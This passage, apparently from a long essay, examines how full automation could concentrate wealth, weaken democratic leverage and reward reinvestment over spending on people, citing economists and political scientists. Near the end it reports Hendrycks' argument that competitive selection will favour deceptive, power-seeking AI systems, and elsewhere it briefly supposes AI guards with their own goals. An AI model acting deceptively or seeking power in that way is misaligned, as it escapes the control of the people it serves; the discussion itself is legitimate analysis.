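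American antitrust law began as a defence against this kind of power. Senator John Sherman said in 1890 that people who would not accept an emperor "should not submit to an autocrat of trade". In the 1970s and 1980s the aim narrowed to protecting consumers, for instance from high prices. Carvalho wants regulators to return to the older aim and to measure control across the whole economy. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of firms' market shares within one industry, so it might barely move if an AI company bought a power station, a chip factory and a haulage firm.

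He also gives an example of how control can spread through layers of ownership. An investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

Some of the pressure to enforce competition policy could come from rival owners, who do not want to depend on another company. Carvalho expects the AI industry to lobby hard against it, and thinks citizens may have to rely on divisions within the elite. But competition would not give anyone an income, and owners who disagree on everything else might all oppose paying for other people's pensions. Carvalho notes that if AI became cheap enough for small firms to run, the largest companies would lose some of their power, but owners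 would still have little need for workers.

Goldstein and Salib see an advantage in concentrated ownership of AI labour. If a single private company owned all of it, they argue, it would be politically easy to tax the company heavily or take it over, because almost no voters would lose by it. Carvalho fears that a company of that size would control the government first. Competition regulators would probably have to act early, since they could do little to a company that already controlled the government.

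### Votes that still count

Selectorate theory is a theory in political science of why elected leaders provide public services. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power and explains their spending by how many people they have to satisfy to do so. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them $10 million. An elected leader who needs 20 million votes could give each supporter only $500, and would probably win more votes by building hospitals that all of them could use. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in the far future, and the calculation does not depend on whether the voters have jobs.

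But if AI systems could vote, anyone able to run millions of copies of an AI that votes as they want could win an election by buying enough computers. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a particular person. Other systems might vote under a cap on their total share of the vote, or the law might limit how fast they could multiply.

Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its council and many countries choose juries. These legislators would need no campaign donors, and the AI industry could not cultivate them in advance. They would have less expertise, and voters could not remove them for poor work. Carvalho thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting, because AI could supply the expertise and a narrow elite serving its own interests is the greater danger.

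All of this assumes that leaders who lose an election will leave office. They often leave partly because they expect to win a later election. Automation would not necessarily change that expectation, but it could make it easier to stay in power by force.

### Whether these institutions depended on people being needed

The main objection to this view is Duvenaud's point that governments treated people well because they needed them. Carvalho puts more weight on the fear of unrest. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes endangered their safety and their factories, and he expects automation to remove that motive. He cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems helped suppress it.

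The rich might also stop needing the wider economy. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, hires staff and buys food, and the state taxes each of these transactions. If the family refitted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, the state would have far fewer transactions to tax. A government could still tax the land and the factory if it were strong enough to collect.

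Acemoglu and Robinson's history gives the objection considerable support. Sweden became a true parliamentary democracy after 1918, when workers' protests made the upper classes fear revolution. In South Africa, black workers weakened apartheid through protests and riots, especially after the Soweto uprising of 1976, and won recognition for their trade unions. In both countries, the economy needed the labour of the people who forced the change.

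Earlier in South Africa's history, the country's institutions prevented black workers for decades from using the power that being needed might have given them. Black miners were essential to the gold industry, yet a 1913 law reserved 93% of the land for the white economy, and other rules kept black people out of almost all skilled work. By 1970, the average white income had risen from about ten times the average black income to about fourteen times.

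Acemoglu and Robinson's model of democratisation, which Goldstein and Salib summarise, helps show the scope of the objection. Suppose the poor can credibly threaten revolt in only one year out of ten. The rich could offer them $1,000 each in that year, but everyone knows the payments would stop once the danger passed. The offer is worth an average of $100 a year, so the poor may prefer to revolt. If the rich give them the vote, the poor can secure $1,000 every year, because withdrawing the vote would take either broad consent or a coup.

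In this model, elites in a dictatorship have no reason to grant the vote if the threat of revolt disappears. The model is more encouraging for existing democracies, because voting rights outlast the threat that produced them. But automated armies might make coups easier.

Even without a coup, a rich minority inside a society's institutions can shut others out of them. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of medieval Venice, where the leading families first shut others out of politics and then banned the contracts that had let people with little money share in long-distance trade. Entrenched law would also have to withstand this slower kind of attack.

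### Other sources of leverage

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the threat of revolt will disappear. Technology might give ordinary citizens very destructive weapons, so rulers could have more to fear from their citizens than they do now. The AI systems that guard a ruler might also have goals of their own, and if they were poor they might demand redistribution too. But a frightened government might respond to such weapons with closer surveillance, and payments to AI systems need not benefit humans.

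Goldstein and Salib make a stronger reply to the comparison between automated societies and rentier states. The comparison draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who, they point out, was describing states that live on income from abroad which only a few citizens help to produce. A state that taxed privately owned machines at home would still need the owners' cooperation, and owners could threaten to stop production just as workers once did. The owners' threat would help the public only if the public owned a large share of the machines and the government could not seize them and run them itself. Elsewhere, however, Goldstein and Salib count on voters being able to expropriate a dominant AI company.

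### Conviction and generosity

Institutions can also last because people believe in them. Apartheid is an ugly example. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, it rested on a coalition of white workers, farmers and mine-owners, forced industrialists to pay white workers high wages, and held back economic growth. Self-interest explains much of that coalition, but the case shows that a state can maintain an expensive way of sharing wealth for decades if the policy has political support. A society that believes everyone deserves a decent living might accept a similar cost.

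Carvalho doubts that elites would keep such a conviction. Even feudal lords had customary obligations and dealt every day with the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran their estates. Owners served entirely by machines might rarely meet anyone poorer than themselves. This is less of a danger where elections still decide policy, because voters are then the ones who need to hold the conviction, and most of them would be living on the payments.

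Some of the elite may care about people anyway, and they would not need to be very generous, since a small part of a vast automated income could support everyone. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, and the fund could give money to charities or directly to groups of people. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together devote roughly a fifth of the company to public purposes.

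These commitments are large, but the company will own the fund and had not explained how it would govern the fund when it announced the commitments. The intended beneficiaries have no vote and no legal right to a payment. Companies in 2026 still need customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, so their generosity is limited evidence of how owners would behave once they needed none of these.

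Uncertainty may give the rich a better reason to accept binding rules now. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to treat broadly held AI shares as insurance, because nobody yet knows how the technology will develop. An investor who could still lose out has a selfish reason to support a guaranteed income. Carvalho urges governments to act before it is clear who the winners will be.

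## How much spending on people slows an automated economy

Voters who keep control of their government may decide to provide well for themselves while a neighbouring state invests the same money in factories. How far they would fall behind depends on how much growth depends on saving. At present this dependence is weaker than most people expect, but full automation could make it much stronger.

Spending on people slows an automated economy mainly by lowering the reinvestment share, the part of income that goes into new factories, robots and other capital. It doesn't lower that share if the money would otherwise have gone on weapons or palaces.

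### While labour is scarce

A workshop with ten tailors gains a great deal from its first ten sewing machines and very little from the eleventh, because nobody is free to use it. Machines also wear out, so a workshop with more machines has more to replace. A society that reinvests a fixed share of its output therefore eventually spends all its investment on replacements. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) compares capital to water in a leaky bucket. The fuller the bucket, the faster it leaks, until the leak matches the flow from the tap.

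Capital stops growing when investment equals wear, or sY = δK, where Y is output, K is capital, s is the reinvestment share and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Capital per unit of output is then K/Y = s/δ, so a society that raises s from 20% to 25% ends up with 25% more capital for each unit of output. If a third of income goes to capital and the rest to labour, as in the usual textbook model, this raises its output by about 12%. After that it grows no faster than before, because further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

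This helps explain how countries with generous pensions have kept up with neighbours that spend less. They may end up somewhat poorer than those neighbours, but the gap stops widening.

### When capital replaces labour

Machines that can operate, repair and build one another don't need human workers, so twice as many machines can produce twice as much, at least until land, energy or something else runs short. Let r be the yearly income from each unit of capital after paying for wear, and let Y now stand for total income after paying for wear. The growth rate follows in three steps.

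1. Income is proportional to capital, so Y = rK.
2. The society adds a share s of its income to its capital, so capital increases by srK in a year.
3. Dividing this increase by K shows that capital grows at the rate sr, and income grows at the same rate.

In an automated economy, the growth rate is the share of income reinvested multiplied by the return on capital. A society that reinvests less than its rival therefore grows more slowly for as long as it does so, and the gap between them keeps widening. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give this as a reason why taxes on capital would harm growth more than they do today.

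If machines wear out quickly, it matters whether income is measured before or after replacing them. Suppose capital produces 60% of its own value each year and half of that goes on replacements, leaving a net return r of 30%. A society that spends a fifth of its total output on people then grows at only 18% a year (0.8 × 60% − 30%), and one that spends half doesn't grow at all.

### Two societies that start equal

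Suppose two societies start with the same capital and earn 30% a year on it. The rates compound continuously, so 30% comes to about 35% over a calendar year. This is a very fast economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth in world output "explosive" when it exceeds 30% a year. One society reinvests all its income. The other at first spends 20% of its income on people and reinvests the rest.

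If the second society always spends 20% of its income on people, it grows at 0.8 × 30% = 24% a year, 6 percentage points slower than its rival. After 50 years it is e^(−0.06 × 50), or about 5%, of its rival's size.

The result is very different if the generous society keeps spending the same amount on people while its income grows. Suppose each society starts with an income of 100, which requires capital of 333 at a 30% return, and the generous one spends 20 a year on people. Capital of 67 yields 20 a year indefinitely, so the generous society can set aside 67 for its people and use the other 267 exactly as its rival uses the whole 333. The 267 and the 333 both grow at 30% a year. The 67 doesn't grow and soon becomes negligible, so the generous society settles at 267/333, or 80%, of its rival's size. The rival takes about nine months to grow from 80 to 100, so the generous society stays about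 nine months behind.

If spending grows by 10% a year, the capital set aside to fund it must grow at the same rate. That growth uses 10 points of the capital's 30% return and leaves 20 points to spend, so the society must set aside 100 to fund initial spending of 20. It has 233 left, or 70% of its rival's capital. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Yearly growth in spending on people | Spending after 50 years, compared with the start | Eventual size, compared with the rival | Delay behind the rival |
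|---|---|---|---|
| None | the same | 80% | 9 months |
| 10% | 148 times | 70% | 14 months |
| 20% | 22,000 times | 40% | 3 years |
| 24% (always 20% of income) | 163,000 times | 5% after 50 years, and falling | 10 years after 50 years, and growing |

How much spending on people slows growth depends mostly on whether it keeps pace with output. A society could make its spending on people 148 times as large in 50 years and still be only 14 months behind a rival that spent nothing. This supports the premise that a decent life for everyone would take too small a share of automated income to slow growth much, which people need if they hope to rely on the strategy-stealing assumption. But the premise fails if spending rises almost as fast as income.

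The starting share also matters. If a society began by spending 70% of its income on people, which is closer to what most countries consume today, and then kept the amount fixed, it would end up at 30% of its rival's size, about four years behind.

A real rival would not reinvest everything, either. If it spent 15% of its income on weapons and palaces, it would grow at 25.5% a year. After 50 years, a society that always spent 20% of its income on people would be 47% of the rival's size, compared with 5% if the rival reinvested everything. These figures don't account for whether the rival would use the weapons.

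How far a society falls behind depends more on how much its rival grows than on how many years pass. Suppose a society always spends a share c of its income on people, while a rival that started at the same size reinvests everything. Once the rival has grown by a factor of G, the society is G^(−c) times the rival's size. After the rival has grown a thousandfold, a society that spends 20% is a quarter of the rival's size, and one that spends 1% is 93% of it.

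### Whether spending would keep pace

Nobody knows how fast people's wants would grow in an economy that doubled every two or three years. Past automation suggests that they could grow along with output for a long time, because people found new things to buy. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. Someone who assumed that people would always want the same goods might have expected them to tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, but singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

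The economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who took part in the same interview, thinks people usually reach a point where they have enough comfort and start to pursue admiration. He gives the example of industrialists who built libraries. But having contented people helps a society compete only if the society reinvests what they don't want. If they have all they need and see no reason to build more machines, a more ambitious rival will still overtake them.

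Some spending also slows growth less than its price suggests. Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because another person provides them, such as a diagnosis from a human doctor. When one citizen pays another for piano lessons, the lessons take up the teacher's time, which the machine economy doesn't need. Growth slows only when one of them buys something that takes machines, land or energy to produce. A society whose people spent most of their money on one another's services could record high consumption in its national accounts and still reinvest nearly everything its machines made.

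Giving people a fixed share of income, however, could leave a society far behind in a long competition. Growiec and colleagues favour giving people stakes in productive capital, partly because these keep pace with the economy automatically. If citizens owned 40% of the capital and spent everything it earned, the society would grow at 18% a year while a rival that reinvested everything grew at 30%. The citizens could avoid this by reinvesting most of their dividends and letting their spending grow by, say, 10% a year. Within decades they would be far richer than people are today, but they would have to spend an ever smaller fraction of what they earned.

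### Why the most patient savers end up with most of the capital

In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved that if households differ in patience and cannot borrow against future wages, the most patient household owns all the capital in the long run.

Suppose one household saves whenever it can earn more than 3% a year, and another only when it can earn more than 5%. While the return is above 3%, the first household keeps adding capital, which drives the return down because labour is scarce. As the return approaches 3%, the second household stops saving and spends its wealth until none is left. In Becker's model it still has wages to live on, but after full automation it would have no wages either.

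The mechanism changes if capital replaces labour so completely that adding more capital no longer lowers the return. The less patient household can then keep getting richer. Under a common assumption about preferences, each household spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its rate of impatience. With a 30% return and impatience rates of 3% and 5%, the two households' wealth grows at 27% and 25% a year. If they start with equal wealth, after 50 years the less patient household is 37% as rich as the other.

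Trammell and Patel expect differences in saving to determine who owns the wealth in an automated world. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because the build-up of capital lowered returns and raised wages, which limited inequality, but that full automation would end this effect. They suggest that even if everyone saved the same share and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, compared with the highest national figure on record of 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising from there, because some people save more than others and large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors.

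They also expect large fortunes to last longer than in the past, when heirs often squandered them and foundations gave them away. In an automated world, owners might live much longer or bind their heirs to a plan, and a family that squandered its capital could never earn it back by working.

A government with pensions to pay every year might also avoid risks that a rival with no people to support would accept, and so grow more slowly even with the same reinvestment share. Investors who take too little risk see their wealth grow slowly, but those who take too much eventually lose nearly everything. The Kelly rule is a formula for the level of risk that gives the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel note that people who roughly follow it will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, even if everyone else saves as much and has the same opportunities.

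Imas objected that people rarely want wealth purely for its own sake. Patel answered that a few exceptions are enough, because their wealth grows faster than everyone else's. That argument is more convincing for private fortunes than for states, because an owner can leave instructions to a trust, while a state would have to stick to its plan through decades of changing governments.

The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts the arithmetic but does not accept the premises that people would remain the main owners of capital and that courts would respect their property indefinitely, even when it included whole galaxies. If AI systems could own property, those instructed to maximise returns would outgrow every human saver. Then even the thriftiest human society might lose to competitors with no people. thezvi also points out that if people stayed in control, a very small tax could keep everyone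 in great material comfort. The fixed-amount calculation suggests that such a tax need not slow a society's growth much.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries having workers who could produce much more once the country imported modern equipment and methods. If machines replaced workers, this advantage would disappear, and countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

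Minerals and energy would help some countries. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Spending on people could widen the gap further, because basic needs take a larger share of a small income. Suppose one country has a capital income of $80,000 a person and another has $4,000, and each spends $2,000 on every person. The rich country spends 2.5% of its income and the poor one 50%. By the method used above, their economies settle at 97.5% and 50% of the size they would have reached by spending nothing on people. The rich country starts 20 times as rich as the poor one and ends up 39 times as rich, although both spend the same amount on each person. If basic needs cost the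 poor country $4,000 a person, it would not grow at all.

Trammell recommends that poor countries buy shares in the world's AI economy now, through a national fund or by helping citizens to invest. Returns would be high enough for modest savings to buy a great deal later. Imas mentions that new technology might also let some of these countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did by taking up mobile banking faster than Germany. Foreign shares could protect a country's income, but they would not give it factories, and the countries with the factories might one day refuse to pay foreign shareholders.

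The gap would widen even between equally thrifty countries if growth accelerated as economies got bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one country is growing at 3% a year and another is 80% of its size. After 30 years the larger country has grown tenfold and is growing at 30% a year, and the smaller one has fallen to 29% of the larger one's size. The smaller country is about eight years behind at both dates, but eight years of growth now make a much larger difference in size. In the same way, a generous society could stay nine months behind its rival and still keep shrinking relative to it.

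Trade and imitation make it harder for one country to outgrow the others. Countries that trade freely grow together, and those that are behind can copy inventions that the leader had to discover. Forethought tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. A society that had fallen behind because it spent more on its people could also copy inventions.

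### How soon saving would become so important

Growth can continue at the rate sr only if the return stays high as capital accumulates. Albrecht doubts it will. Investors want compensation for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and for the value their machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps arriving. If it loses 30% a year, capital has to produce at least 33% of its value a year, or investors will stop adding to it. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might stop rising at 70% or 80%. In that case, as today, a higher reinvestment share would make a society's economy larger but would not make it grow faster in the long run.

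Albrecht's objection is less convincing for rival states than for private investors. A chip whose price has fallen 30% because better chips exist can still do as much work as when it was new, so the fall in price hurts its owner more than it reduces the country's productive capacity. A government that fears its neighbours may also keep investing when returns are too low for private savers.

During the transition, automation may still depend on workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which part of the money for new machines comes from wages. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can dry up its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving by the owners of machines covers the whole cost of maintaining the system and automating further:

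s_K Y_K + s_A Y_A ≥ T

Here Y_K is the income from physical capital, and Y_A is the income from "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do workers' tasks. The owners save shares s_K and s_A of these incomes, and T is the yearly cost of continuing to automate.

Suppose an economy with an output of 100 pays 35 to physical capital, 25 to artificial labour and 40 to workers. Owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10%, so owners save 24 and workers save 4. If T is 26, the economy still needs 2 of the workers' savings. If 10 of income then moves from workers to artificial labour, the owners' savings rise to 28, which is above T, and the economy has broken away even though its output has not grown. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output, and that breakaway can come before full automation.

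In the model, building more artificial labour raises total wages if it is a poor enough substitute for human labour and lowers them if it is a close substitute. Near full automation, total wages may collapse while average pay in the few remaining jobs rises.

Breakaway would remove one practical reason for a government to keep workers prosperous, since impoverishing them would no longer risk slowing automation. Spending on people could postpone breakaway. If taxes reduced the owners' saving rate in the example from 40% to 35%, their savings would fall from 28 to 24.5, and the economy would need workers' savings again. However, people who received the tax money might save some of it, and a country that could borrow abroad would depend less on its own workers than the model implies.

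### When land or energy runs short

No economy could grow at 30% a year for long on one planet. In the worked example, the rival's output would grow about three-million-fold in 50 years, and land, energy or minerals would probably run short well before then.

Scarce land would then limit growth much as scarce labour does now. Each additional machine would add less output, and a society's reinvestment share would affect the size of its economy more than its growth rate. In the simplest model, if land and energy receive half of all income, a society that reinvests a fifth less than its rival ends up with an economy a fifth smaller. If they receive only 5%, its economy ends up at little more than 1% of its rival's size, because machines can multiply much further before the shortage stops them. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to land and energy to rise towards 100% as solar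 panels and robot factories fill the available land, which would shrink the difference in size.

Even a ruthless society would eventually have so many machines that another would produce only enough to replace itself, adding nothing to the surplus that the society can spend on weapons, people or anything else. Two societies with the same land and technology could both stop adding machines at that point and have the same surplus every year. If one spent a quarter of its surplus on its people, it would have a quarter less for weapons than a rival that spent nothing on them, which is a serious disadvantage but not one that compounds.

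In this simple model, the yearly surplus equals the income of land and energy. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) similarly argues that once machines can replace workers, the long-run gains go to whatever is in fixed supply. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of it, so a government could tax those gains to support its people without giving anyone a reason to build fewer machines.

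A delay would matter more if the scarce resources were still unclaimed. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Forethought considers whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources, but leaves the question open. If the first to arrive could take that much, a generous society that arrived nine months late might be left with only a small share.

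Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a much worse long run, in which people do not or cannot own advanced AI systems and must compete with them for resources. Korinek (2018) models this formally in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*. In the model, humans and machines share a fixed supply of land and energy, and each population grows or shrinks depending on how much each member gets. If machines can still multiply when land and energy cost more than people can afford, their growing numbers will raise prices to that level.

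Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit at first, because machines make goods cheaply and mostly need resources that matter little to people, such as silicon. Later, they expect land and energy to become expensive. The human population could then decline without anyone starving, because many people might decide they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

This would be a problem for a society that hoped to fall only nine months behind by keeping its spending fixed. The same houses and meals might cost more each year, because the land under the houses could be used for a data centre instead.

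Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell their land and giving them permanent rights to energy, or paying them an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. They compare the result to a "reservation". The ban on sales would matter because AI systems might be more patient than people and able to earn more from the land, so they might make offers that people would find hard to refuse.

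A reservation would protect the people in it from rising prices, but their society would still give up whatever machines could have produced there. If output in a fully developed economy is proportional to the land and energy available to machines, a society that reserves 5% of both for people produces about 5% less than a rival that reserves none, however expensive land and energy become. People now use well under 1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun, though farms take up a much larger share of the land. All this assumes, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge, that highly intelligent machines would respect people's property rights.

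## Whether societies are subject to selection, and how strongly

A society that falls behind its rivals in size may go on living as it likes. The argument from competition holds only if the society eventually loses its territory or its way of life because it fell behind, or is left with a negligible part of the world. This has happened to many societies, but political scientists disagree about how much of it was due to selection and whether selection still affects states today.

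The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and differential success). A population can meet them fully or barely, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, borrow a scale for this from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The populations that meet the conditions most fully have members that copy themselves faithfully, differ in many small ways, and succeed because of their own features more than luck. Boudry and Friederich place empires and human societies among the marginal cases, because some grow more than others but they do not clearly reproduce.

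### How well societies pass on their traits

Governments differ in how much they spend on people. But there are only about 200 states, and far fewer great powers, so chance matters much more than it does among billions of bacteria. If three powers dominate the world and the most generous one loses a war because of a bad general, generosity becomes rarer even though it wasn't a handicap.

Inheritance is weaker still, because a country can change its welfare policy at the next election, whereas an animal cannot change its genes. Countries also borrow laws and institutions from neighbours and enemies. Boudry and Friederich point out that such borrowing, which is common in culture and technology, mixes lines of descent and weakens selection.

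Suppose low-spending societies grow faster than high-spending ones by d per year, and a fraction m of each group switches to the other policy each year. If low spenders have a share x of the world economy, their faster growth raises x by d × x(1 − x) per year, and the switching lowers it by m × (2x − 1). The share settles where these two effects cancel.

| Growth advantage of low spenders | Their eventual share if a policy lasts 50 years on average | Their eventual share if it lasts 1,000 years |
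|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 56% | 91% |
| 6 percentage points | 77% | 98% |

When capital earns 30% a year, a society that always spends 20% of its income on people gives up six percentage points of annual growth. Such generous societies would still hold nearly a quarter of the world economy if policies lasted about 50 years. This calculation assumes that governments switch to and from generous policies equally often. If they mostly cut spending out of fear of falling behind, switching would speed up selection.

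### The spread of farming

Because early farmers were worse fed and less healthy than foragers, the writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. He thinks competition between communities plausibly explains the evidence. For Europe, that evidence includes genetic signs that farming spread through the movement of farmers as well as the sharing of the idea.

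A tiny growth advantage would have been enough for farming to spread. If farming populations grew 0.1% a year faster than foraging ones, the ratio of farmers to foragers would have increased 20-fold after 3,000 years. Farming also had time to spread, because the methods that worked in one century still worked in the next.

The spread of farming is good evidence that a way of life can spread while making people worse off. It is less clear that low spending on people would spread in the same way. Farming spread largely because farmland supported more people, and modern states can change their policies far more easily than foragers could become farmers.

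### Why territorial states won in Europe

By the early fourteenth century, three new kinds of government in Europe were competing for the profits of long-distance trade. England and France were becoming territorial states, in which one ruler was supreme within fixed borders. Northern Italy had city-states such as Venice, which ruled over lesser towns. German trading towns had formed leagues, including the Hansa, which had no fixed borders and no clear leader. By about 1650, the territorial states had surpassed both the city-states and the leagues.

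Territorial states did not start out richer than city-states. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, cites an estimate that Venice and its mainland possessions had 60% more revenue than France in the mid-fifteenth century, and more than twice as much as England. He thinks territorial rulers won partly because they could stop towns and lords from putting their own interests first. This let them gradually standardise laws, coins and measures. Late medieval England had perhaps 25,000 local variations in weights and measures alone.

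Territorial rulers could also make promises to foreigners that their subjects had to keep, but the Hansa could not bind its member towns in this way. When England complained that member towns were committing piracy in breach of agreements, the league answered that it had no control over individual towns.

Conquest was only one of the ways territorial states replaced their rivals. Territorial rulers encroached on the Hansa's towns, some towns left the league for a prince's protection, and German princes copied the territorial states' administration. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but accepted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as independent cities. Spruyt concludes that the league was rejected because of how it was organised, since single cities with far fewer resources were accepted. The Italian city-states declined slowly until Napoleon absorbed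 them.

Spruyt accepts that new trade routes and better ships also hurt the losers, so it is hard to say how much their institutions mattered. But there is some hope for a society that spends generously on people, because in his account governments with less money outlasted richer ones by being better organised and keeping their word to other governments.

### Competition and new technology

Fear of rivals can change a society even if nobody attacks it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how fast countries took up twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. Governments often block new technology to protect established industries. Milner and Solstad expected governments to block it less when power was spread more evenly among states, because wars and military disputes are then more common.

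They used a standard index of how concentrated power is. Each state has a share π of the world's capabilities, which is the average of its shares of total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With n states, the index is

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

It is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total would score 0.26.

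In 82,567 observations, a fall in the index from 0.28 to 0.24 (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise in the rate of adoption from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over twenty years, use of a typical technology would grow 2.3-fold at the slower rate and 3-fold at the faster one. The relationship was about 20% stronger when televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a war, were excluded.

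Sweden is the main example. Its parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways when the Crimean War broke out over a thousand miles away in October 1853. It soon agreed to fund them, and supporters compared the railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

This is fairly good evidence that rivalry changes what governments do, although something else may have driven both trends. For instance, when Milner and Solstad accounted for the worldwide spread of democracy, the estimated effect fell by about a third. The study is weaker evidence about spending on people, because railways and electricity made people richer as well as countries stronger, and the researchers did not test whether threatened governments cut spending that only benefited their people.

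### How rare conquest has become

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. According to *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022), a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world had about a third as many states then as now, so each faced a risk of roughly 1 in 200 a year. At that rate, about one state a year would disappear today.

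Violent state death has been rare since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, which did not change those countries' borders.

Even when conquest was common, it did not consistently remove the weakest states. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that states caught between two rivals are particularly likely to die, because each rival fears the other will seize them first. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death and that victorious states do not survive longer. He includes self-governing territories that lack diplomatic recognition, so his results may not hold for recognised states alone. If survival depends mostly on location and luck, competition will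 not reliably favour any policy.

About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of which ones did.

The political scientist Jason Sharman cites micro-states as evidence against the idea that competition eliminates weak states. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and no army, but has been independent since 1978. Bremen and Hamburg also survived for centuries in a much more violent Europe. But every micro-state could survive even if harsher societies came to own nearly everything else.

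Fazal attributes the decline of conquest mainly to a norm against it that the United States promoted after 1945. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious and that trade let countries buy resources instead of seizing them. Her *State Death* warned that violent takeovers could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Russia's attempt to take the whole of Ukraine in 2022 was exceptional, but RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as "crumbling" and warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps part of the country. The period since 1945 is therefore evidence that selection by conquest can nearly stop for decades, but it is too short to show whether this can last for centuries.

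### Why selection may not finish its work

Selection takes time even when one kind of society has a real advantage. If its economy grows faster than all others by d a year, its share of the world economy takes about 4.4/d years to rise from 10% to 90%. With an advantage of 1 percentage point (d = 0.01), that is about 440 years.

Assadi argues that technology rarely goes so long without changing. If an advantage of 1 point lasted for 50 years, it would raise the share from 10% to only about 15%, and the next technology might favour a different kind of society. He also thinks many countries make themselves less competitive by restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, yet rivals have not displaced them as a result.

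Hanson regards weak selection as a danger in itself. In his recent writing on "cultural drift", he argues that cultures constantly pick up new habits, some harmful, and that the harmful ones build up unless the cultures that have them fail often enough. He thinks this check has weakened over the past few centuries, because peace and wealth keep badly adapted cultures alive, many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, and norms change faster than they used to. His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects that if the trend continues, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will replace much of the present population.

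Boudry and Friederich are more optimistic about the same trend. Low birth rates and low infant mortality mean that fewer people live with the famine and early death that drive natural selection. They also note that people increasingly redesign their legal systems and other traditions deliberately instead of leaving them to evolve. Hanson would answer that people often redesign things badly. His worry does not imply that societies will drift towards generosity, because without competition a society might just as easily drift into neglecting its people.

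### Dog breeding and wild evolution

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape advanced AI, because companies and armies will try many systems, keep the most effective ones and copy them, a process that meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects the winning systems to be deceptive and power-seeking. Someone could argue in the same way that competition between states will produce ruthless states.

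Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary in temperament, pass it on, and have more or fewer puppies because of it. But many breeders want gentle dogs and do not let aggressive ones breed, so many breeds are gentle. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only if nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. When somebody chooses, the result depends on what they want. Some breeders have wanted fighting dogs, just as armies may want lethal machines.

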